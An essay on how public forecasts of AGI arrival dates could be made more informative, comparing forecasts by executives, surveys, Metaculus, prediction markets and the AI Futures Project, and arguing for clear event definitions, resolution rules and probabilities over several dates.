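# How to Make Public Debate about AI Arrival Dates More Informative

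## Who forecasts the arrival of AGI, and what makes a forecast informative

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ, sometimes widely. Beliefs about when AI will reach such a milestone are called timelines. Company heads, academics, professional forecasters and journalists all publish timelines, and the predicted dates have become much closer. A chart in *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, shows that over five years, users of the forecasting website Metaculus went from predicting AGI in about 50 years to predicting it in about five. In November 2026, one prominent group of forecasters named 2027 as the likely year for AI that can take over AI research.

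Most of these forecasts reach the public as a single date, which may come from a survey of thousands of people, a computer model, or a remark in a magazine interview.

### How people arrive at a date

Company heads mostly give their own judgement, in conversation. They know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but the public hears their forecasts through journalists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he believes AGI "could arrive" in that time, while The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that he "now expects" it. Those are different forecasts, and neither article gives a probability that would show which one he meant.

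Investors, critics and academics also forecast from personal judgement. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) introduces the ninth edition of his yearly survey of the field. He has invested in AI companies since 2013 and grades his own predictions each autumn. The last of his nine new predictions, on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) page, reads in full "AGI 2027." Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, predicted in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord drew a curve of probabilities over the coming century, which is still one man's judgement but shows how unsure he is.

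The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of researchers who had presented at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting it, which is one reason to ask other people too. LEAP, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, also includes superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Its latest dates for AGI are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

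On crowd platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can forecast the answer to a question that has written rules for deciding it, and the site combines the forecasts. In prediction markets, traders buy a contract that pays out if the event happens, and its price serves as a rough probability. But the crowd is self-selected, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, describes Metaculus forecasters as people "unusually into AI". In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used the Metaculus definition of AGI, and their median forecast was only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT was released, which partly explains the gap between their forecast and those on Metaculus.

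Quantitative models turn a measured trend into a date. One of the forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, is for the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The original model started from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The modellers used time horizons to set how much effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, and then projected when a company would have that much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

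They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. If uplift is 1.5 today, the excess over 1 is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, for an uplift of 5. It is hard to know today's uplift, how long the doubling will continue, and what level counts as full automation.

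The same group is better known for a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wrote out a possible future one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and wrote another, drawing on trends, war games and expert feedback. Writing a scenario forces people to be concrete, but the whole sequence is much less likely than any one step in it. The title also misled people, because 2027 was the group's single most likely year and their median dates were later.

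### Forecasts in circulation in late 2026

| Who | When stated | Event | Statistic | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, as reported by Tom's Guide and The Free Press Journal | October 2026 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | "Two to three years"; **no probability** | **Not stated** |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can do all parts of AI research | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
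| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| LEAP experts, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at up to five times the human cost | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 (superforecasters' median: 2047) | That most panellists agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (80% chance) |
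| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system", by the site's written criteria | October 2032, the crowd's estimate | **Not stated** |
| AI Impacts survey, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI; full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation | Medians 2047 (HLMI) and 2116 (FAOL) | For HLMI, that science goes on without major disruption |
| Toby Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI: could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | **Not stated** |
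| Nathan Benaich, State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI"; **no definition** | "2027"; **no probability** | **Not stated** |
| Gary Marcus | Around the end of 2025 | "AGI"; **no definition in the forecast itself** | Not in 2026 or 2027; **no probability** | **Not stated** |

The dates run from 2027 to 2116, partly because the forecasts answer different questions. The two AI Impacts medians come from one survey of one profession in one year, but they are 69 years apart because the questions differ. Metaculus has a similar but smaller gap. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", four years before the date in the table.

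LEAP's 2050 is not the year by which experts give AGI even odds, either. It holds only if AGI comes before 2100, to which they give 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and even odds arrive somewhere in the late 2050s. (Medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly, so this is rough.)

Conditions can also hide agreement. Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall probability is then 36%. She could endorse the AI Futures Project's forecast and also say that SAR will probably not arrive in 2027, without contradicting herself. Hassabis and Ord might likewise agree, since AGI could arrive around 2029 and take another nine years to double the pace of science.

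Lee's (2026) Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") compares Benaich, the AI Futures Project and LEAP in much the same way. It lists the definition as "none" only for Benaich.

An informative forecast lets a reader tell what would prove it wrong, what evidence and assumptions it is based on, and how it differs from a rival forecast.

### What would prove the forecast wrong

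Most of Benaich's other predictions can be checked. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, and in a year anyone can look up whether they did. His forecast "AGI 2027." doesn't define AGI, so the grader has to choose what counts. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that the best current AI already counts as AGI. By that standard, Benaich's forecast came true before he made it, and Marcus was wrong when he wrote. By LEAP's standard, Benaich will probably be wrong, since its median expert puts the chance at around 20% even by 2039. The deadline is also unclear, because the report comes out in October and its 2027 edition would grade the forecast more than two months before the year ends.

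Writing a definition down is necessary but may not be enough. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. This definition is clear, but a company may never face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer its preference from other evidence. LEAP lets a majority of its own panel decide, which guarantees an answer, though strictly one about what the panellists believe. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which involves training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity. His forecast of two to three years would be easy to check if it referred to this test, but neither account of the interview establishes that it does.

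The test applies slightly differently to a forecast in probabilities, because no single outcome refutes a 40% chance. Readers need a rule that settles whether the event happened by the date, so that they can score the forecast. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% for TED-AI, apparently a range across several authors, has a deadline but no single number to score, so each author would need to give their own.

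### What evidence and assumptions produce it

On this test the AI Futures Project does far better than most. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for their November forecast was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. The report estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters then compared several methods. Extrapolating how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work put SAR in mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation put it in late 2027. Their full model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November, gave a median of February 2027. The choice of method alone moves the date by well over a year, and a reader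 who distrusts the METR figure knows which results to discount.

That figure is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The forecasters disclosed what they relied on, but outsiders cannot inspect it, so the forecast deserves less weight. It is still better than a forecast that gives no evidence to argue about. Tom's Guide attributes Hassabis's growing confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents. Such progress is a reason to move a date closer, but nothing connects it to 2028 in particular.

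### How it differs from a rival forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the probability of SAR in 2027, which he puts under 50%, "but not so far under". Because both sides forecast the same event for the same year, readers can see that they differ modestly on its probability. A headline would make this look like a disagreement about whether the intelligence explosion is coming.

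In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the evidence behind the forecasts. He compares forecasts built on METR's benchmark tasks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own daily work. The real work is messier, and the tasks that AI can finish are much shorter. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Readers can check his argument against later data. His case weakens if the internal data catch up with the benchmarks, and the case for AGI arriving in 2027 weakens if the gap keeps widening.

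The simplest way to make rival forecasts comparable is to ask several people the same question. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a full set of probabilities for the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out that the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Agreeing on the question still won't settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

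### RAND's verdict on the field

Sarma and colleagues call the infrastructure for AGI forecasting immature, in part because the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation of its influential models. Resolved forecasts let people check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur. Weather forecasts can be checked daily, but a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047 may not be resolved for two decades. In independent validation, people outside the modelling team would challenge a model's core assumptions, vary its inputs and compare its past predictions with what happened. RAND wants the institutions that do this to be independent of the companies whose future the forecasts concern.

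RAND discloses that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting of that study, while human researchers directed, fact-checked, peer-reviewed and revised it. Those models come from three of the companies whose progress forecasters are trying to predict. This matters less because the study's verdict rests on the lack of resolved forecasts, which is easy to confirm. No forecast of AGI's arrival in the table has an agreed result. Benaich has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, but none of the 69 was about when AGI would arrive.

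RAND also finds that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats their agreement as strengthening the evidence. I would give this agreement less weight than RAND does, because the people behind each method can read the others' results.

The shortage of results should start to ease soon. The forecasts by Marcus and Benaich, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for SAR, all fall due by the end of 2027. So does one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Whether anyone can grade these forecasts depends on how they were worded when published.

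## Name the event that is being forecast

A person who says "AGI by 2030" may mean that the first AGI system will exist by then, that businesses will be using it, or that it will have changed the economy. Sarma and colleagues treat these as three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use the capability in common products and everyday work. Societal change comes when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or international politics are large enough to measure.

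In one example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both can be right, because the researcher is dating a capability and the economist is dating one of its effects. A 15-year lag would even be short by past standards. After American factories began to adopt electricity, manufacturing productivity took two to four decades to rise. On that pattern, a technology that firms first adopted in 2030 would raise measured productivity between 2050 and 2070. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But signing up for a chatbot is far easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so user numbers are weak evidence about when the labour market will change.

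The researcher and the economist may still disagree, for example if the researcher also expects mass unemployment by 2032. Asking both of them for a date for each event would show whether they do.

The choice of stage also affects what people do with a forecast. A dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used, so safety rules need to track capabilities. Policy on jobs and education can wait for signs of economic change. In 2024 wargames, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

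### What the main definitions require

| Target | What has to be true | Standard of comparison | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter, 2018) | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most of it | Humans, unspecified | None |
| HLMI (AI Impacts survey) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Human workers | Below the human cost |
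| Automated Coder, AC (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | The company's own engineers | None stated |
| SAR (AI Futures Project) | AI can do all parts of AI research | The best human researchers, working without AI | None stated |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Top human experts | None |
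| AGI (LEAP) | AI does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than nine in ten professionals | Five times the human cost |
| Psychometric score (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) | AI gets full marks on tests of ten areas of cognition | A well-educated adult | None |
| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change how things turn out | None | None |

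These definitions differ most in breadth. An AI that could do all AI research but not a tax return would count as SAR and perhaps AC, but would meet no other definition in the table. A machine that could do all office work but not repair a boiler might meet LEAP's definition, but it would not meet HLMI's, which covers every task. An early definition in METR's *AGI*, from 1997, was broad in a different way because it required AI usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

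Cost can matter as much. An AI that does an accountant's work very well for three times an accountant's pay would be within LEAP's cost limit but over HLMI's.

Even the same abbreviation can have different definitions. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much easier standard than the one AI Impacts uses. Sarma and colleagues give both definitions, but in one passage they mistakenly attach the easier one to the AI Impacts survey. A reader who matched that survey's median of 2047 to the easier definition would think AI researchers expect slower progress than they do.

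OpenAI's definition has a different problem. The words "most" and "economically valuable" leave open which tasks count, and the answer changes as AI improves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that tasks become cheaper once AI automates them, and people move to work that AI cannot yet do. If AI took over translation and the price collapsed, translation would be a smaller part of the economy's valuable work. AI could keep taking over tasks this way without ever reaching "most". Specifying the tasks in advance would avoid this.

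Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use on people. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. Such scores are useful because they show progress long before anyone claims AGI, but a high total can hide a crippling gap. Few employers would hire a person who forgot everything overnight, yet if the ten areas counted equally, a system with no long-term memory and perfect scores in the other nine areas would get 90%.

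The point of no return is the vaguest target in the table. thezvi lists it among the events that people may mean by "timelines" and gives an example of the confusion it easily causes. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such language as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like a gradual loss of influence.

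### Three tests of a good target

The event should matter enough that somebody would act differently if they knew its date. Outsiders should be able to judge from public evidence whether it has happened. It should also be hard to bring about without the ability it is supposed to indicate.

It is hard to find an event that passes all three. The point of no return matters about as much as any event could, but nobody could confirm on the day that it had passed. The automation of AI research matters because it might speed up everything else, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of it, but the evidence is inside the companies. Training compute is easier to observe from outside, but the same amount of compute can produce systems of very different ability, a developer can stay just under a threshold, and companies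 often keep the figures secret.

Benchmarks are easy to judge, but companies can train models to score well on them. At the other extreme, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner mentions civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Everyone would notice such growth and no company could fake it, but a government that waited for it would have no time left to prepare.

One way around the conflict is to forecast two events and say how likely the second is if the first happens. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, which is another of RAND's suggested triggers. She might then give a 50% chance that, if this happens, AI will fully automate AI research within two years. The software milestone can be checked in public, and readers can see from the 50% how much she thinks it matters.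 A critic could accept her 60% but give full automation only a 10% chance of following, and both would then know that they disagree about what the milestone would lead to.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI", part by part

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. An earlier copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not have "weakly" in its title. It defines AGI as a single software system that passes four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person.

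The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. Judges question a hidden human and a hidden machine that imitates a person, and try to tell them apart. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one with an opponent. The result depends a lot on the judges' skill.

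The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, a narrow test of language and everyday knowledge. Each schema is a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and only common sense settles which. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy.

The mathematics requirement is a score at the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. That limit guards against memorised answers, but outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, which makes it harder to judge whether the system has met the requirement.

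Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. This requires learning something unfamiliar fairly quickly.

The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, say, or to name the objects in the game while it plays, so a developer may not simply join four specialised programs together. Either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria settles the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be well before the vote.

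*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four tests met. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different systems, and the question requires a single system to pass every test. A newer model may well be able to pass all three, but someone would still have to demonstrate it.

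Between October 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's estimate in Anthony's question also slipped by about ten months, from 17 October 2027 to August 2028, even though the best AI systems were improving quickly. One plausible explanation is that no company has much reason to teach its flagship model to play an old video game under these particular limits. If so, Metaculus users are partly forecasting when somebody will bother to run the test.

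The criteria don't require the system to do a job, work alone for days or cost less than a person. Metaculus describes the bar as "arguably somewhat lower" than the one in a companion question. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms will generally and probably give earlier dates than surveys that use broader definitions, because a platform has to narrow AGI down to something checkable, and narrower targets are easier to hit.

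### A company's announcement is a different event

Traders in Solflare's market *When will any company achieve AGI?* are betting on an announcement. The market pays out if any company officially announces before 2031 that it has achieved AGI. The company must make the claim outright, so phrases like "near-AGI" and "AGI-level" do not count. In June 2026, prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

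The market's title is about when a company will achieve AGI, but its rules don't require anyone to examine an AI system. This is why its 73% chance before 2031 can be compatible with the LEAP experts' roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The prices also imply that if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, there is only a 25% chance (9 points out of the remaining 36) that one will do so in the next two years, which is odd for a technology that improves every year. The cause could be thin trading, or traders may be thinking more about publicity than about progress.

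The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to say whether a company has announced AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he expected people to look back and date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reported from the briefing that when a reporter asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said he personally thought it had. Yet Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials, and only days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best.

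Traders could argue either way about whether that was an official announcement, without knowing anything about what Astra can do. Brockman was speaking for the company at a company briefing, but he gave the answer as his own opinion.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports Gary Marcus's objection that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus shared his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points.

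Companies have strong reasons to announce early. Narayanan and Kapoor mention market share, the ability to attract staff, and company valuations that may depend on promises of AGI. A company with a qualifying system might instead stay silent because it faces legal limits or wants to keep an advantage. The announcement can therefore come before the capability, long after it, or never. Metaculus has separate questions for the two events. In October 2025, it listed the question on weakly general AI and another on whether a major AI lab would claim AGI that year. Its users gave such a claim a 1% chance.

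An announcement market is a reasonable guide to what companies will claim. A headline based on this market should keep the word "claim", as in "Traders see a 64% chance that a company will claim AGI before 2029".

### Turning "AGI within three years" into a forecast

Suppose an executive says on 1 October 2026 that AGI will arrive within three years, and explains that he means AI that can do office work as well as the people who do it for a living. The statement still needs a threshold, a cost limit, a date, a source of evidence and a judge.

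To set the threshold, the test's organizers choose 20 office occupations now. When the test is due, they collect 25 recently finished projects from each occupation, along with the fee the human charged for each project. One AI system works from the same brief as the human, with no other help. A professional in the field then compares the two results without knowing which is which and picks the better one. The AI passes an occupation if it wins at least 13 of the 25 comparisons, and it must pass 18 of the 20 occupations to meet the threshold.

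This test is stricter than it looks. An AI exactly as good as the humans would win half its comparisons on average, so it would have an even chance of passing in each occupation and would pass in about 10 of the 20. To have an even chance of passing in 18, it would need to win about 61% of comparisons. If the executive means "as good as", he should require passes in fewer occupations or set a lower pass mark. Counting by occupation prevents excellent results in some fields from making up for failure in others. An AI that won every comparison in 16 occupations and none in the other four would fail, despite winning 80% of comparisons overall.

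Running the AI must cost no more than the human's fee. Without this limit, a company could pay for thousands of attempts at each project and submit the best. LEAP's limit of five times the human cost would also be defensible and would probably give an earlier date.

The deadline for publishing the results is 30 September 2029. The forecast is therefore about a public demonstration, and a company might have a good enough system in private some months earlier.

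The evidence has to come from a tester that AI companies do not fund, using unpublished projects. The tester should also fix the test conditions beforehand, because scores can depend heavily on them. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard conditions and 99.9% in a custom set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. A forecast that the best AI would reach 90% would have been right or wrong depending on which set-up counted, and few forecasters would think to specify that.

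The judge is a panel of three people, named today, who settle disputes by majority vote. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void. Counting it as wrong would make it partly a forecast about whether anyone will pay for testing. The executive's statement now reads:

> By 30 September 2029, an independent tester will publish results showing that one AI system beat human professionals on at least 13 of 25 unpublished projects in each of at least 18 of 20 named office occupations. The system must work only from the client's brief and cost no more than the human's fee. Three named judges will settle any dispute.

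The executive has to agree to this wording because it is a new forecast. Demis Hassabis, for example, defines AGI as having the full range of human abilities, so he could fairly object that a test of office projects leaves out scientific invention. A journalist who drafted the statement without his agreement could not hold him to it.

### The case against AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that forecasters are precisely defining the wrong event. They argue in their essay's subtitle that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and because it quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property.

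They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a problem with the visibility of each. Some refer to AI's effect on the world, like OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". But whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the AI can determine. Others refer to what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands, which is very hard to observe. The most common kind refers to behaviour on benchmarks, but developers can build systems that beat a benchmark without being much use in real work.

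They argue that an invention affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to adapt the law. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built AGI would be "not an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or safety. In a follow-up for AI as Normal Technology, they add that people may not know AGI has been built even after it happens.

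Narayanan and Kapoor's point about visibility has held up well. Informed people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but they would not disagree about whether an explosion had happened. The argument from slow adoption is less complete, because a few users with a dangerous capability can do harm long before most businesses have adopted anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can choose how much power to give an AI, however capable it is, and that companies will have business reasons to supervise it. They make an exception for the possibility that AI might learn to improve itself without limit. They want early warning of that, but they think definitions of AGI would not provide it, since AGI could arrive well before or well after such self-improvement.

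Toner reaches a similar conclusion by pointing to how uneven AI's abilities are. Today's systems are far better than people at some things and much worse at others, so they may meet one definition of AGI years before another. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, it would have met most definitions at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. She notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

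Neither objection rules out forecasting a narrower event. Toner suggests naming the specific change and why it would matter. For example, fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. AI that adapts as well as people do could cause massive, permanent job losses, and AI that no longer needs humans for its energy or chips could dispense with humans. These milestones still need careful definitions, and "adapts as well as people do" would take a lot of work to define, but unlike "AGI", each is tied to a stated consequence.

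Astra's launch included a milestone of this kind. OpenAI said the model was its first to cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems largely by itself. While people argued about the broad threshold, OpenAI acted on this narrow one by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

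Narayanan and Kapoor are also working on narrow thresholds. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable of transforming particular fields. They think these capabilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so a forecaster who wants to engage with them should give separate dates for capability and adoption. She might predict that AI will be able to handle routine insurance claims alone by 2028, and that half of insurers will let it do so by 2032. If AI can do the work in 2028 but half of insurers don't allow it until 2048, her capability forecast was right, but adoption was slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

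## Give probabilities for several dates, in words people read correctly

Even when everyone agrees on how to define an event, a forecaster who names only one year leaves out most of what she believes about when it will happen. Suppose that at the start of 2027 she forecasts when AGI, under a fixed definition, will arrive.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
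|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032–2040 | 24%, the same each year | 76% |
| 2041–2100 | 14%, the same each year | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | |

The last column is her cumulative probability. On a graph, it makes a curve that never falls and that levels off below 100% if she thinks AGI may never come. A percentile is the date at which the curve reaches a given percentage, so her 10th percentile is the end of 2027. The median is the 50th percentile. Her curve is at 45% at the end of 2030 and rises seven points during 2031, so her median is around September 2031. The mode is the most likely single period, which is 2028 if she counts by year, with 14%.

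The mode depends on how she divides up the time. Among the rows of the table, the most likely period is 2032–2040. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought contains a real example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Its most likely year was 2028, which falls in the current US presidential term, but its most likely term was the next one. Ord calculates that the forecast gave the current term 28% and the next one 35%.

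The mean is the average arrival date, with each year weighted by its probability:

mean = sum of (year × probability of arrival in that year)

"Never" is not a year, so it can't be included in this sum. If the forecaster uses the year 3000 for "later or never", her mean is about 2133. With the year 10,000, it is about 2833. No stand-in is better than another, so the mean is undefined. If she treats "never" as infinitely far away, the mean is infinite, even if she gives "never" a one-in-a-million chance.

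She could instead average only the cases where AGI arrives by 2100, which gives a mean of 2037. If she also leaves out the 14% for 2041–2100, the mean drops to 2031. So this mean depends heavily on the part of the forecast she knows least about. But the median stays in 2031 whether the later cases fall in 2045, in 2400 or never, and it exists as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%.

### Three true headlines

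Three newspapers could report her forecast accurately under these headlines:

- "AGI most likely to arrive in 2028, says forecaster"
- "Forecaster gives AGI even odds by 2031"
- "Almost a 50% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2031"

A reader of the first headline would think AGI was nearly here, and a reader of the third might stop thinking about it for years. But the forecaster would bet six to one against AGI arriving in the year the first headline names, and she gives only a 24% chance that it will have arrived by the end of that year. Journalists made this mistake with *AI 2027*.

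The median is usually a better choice, but people misread it too. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, four years away at the time. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. Ord also observes that most people treat a named year as the time when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. In the invented forecast, they would start in 2032, when there would still be a 48% chance that AI had not arrived.

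A reasonable minimum is to give the dates by which the forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 10%, 50% and 90%, plus the chance of "never". Hers would read, "10% by the end of 2027, 50% by autumn 2031, 90% by the end of 2100, and 10% for later or never." The first two dates are less than four years apart and the last two are 69 years apart, which shows how lopsided the forecast is. She should also split the final 10% between "after 2100" and "never", because expecting AI to arrive late is different from thinking it impossible.

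Some forecasters prefer the 25% and 75% dates, which here are January 2029 and August 2040. These are easier to estimate than the extremes. But they leave out the 10% chance of AGI within a year, which might matter more to a government than anything else in the forecast.

Sceptics may not have all three dates. Someone who gives "never" a 30% chance has no 90% date, and someone who gives it 60% has no median either. Both can still give probabilities for fixed dates. If everyone gave a figure for the end of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the invented forecaster would write 45%, 76% and 90%, and a sceptic might write 2%, 10% and 35%. Readers could compare the two at a glance and score each figure on a known day. A forecast also needs the date it was made, since each year without AGI changes the numbers.

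### Ord's case for broad timelines

A forecaster could publish all of this and still be far too confident. Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates.

Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people still disagree. In February 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These are different events, which accounts for some of the gap. But anyone confident in either view has to believe that the other side is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Ord thinks nobody is in a position to believe that, because the experts come from different fields and draw on evidence that no single person can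 judge.

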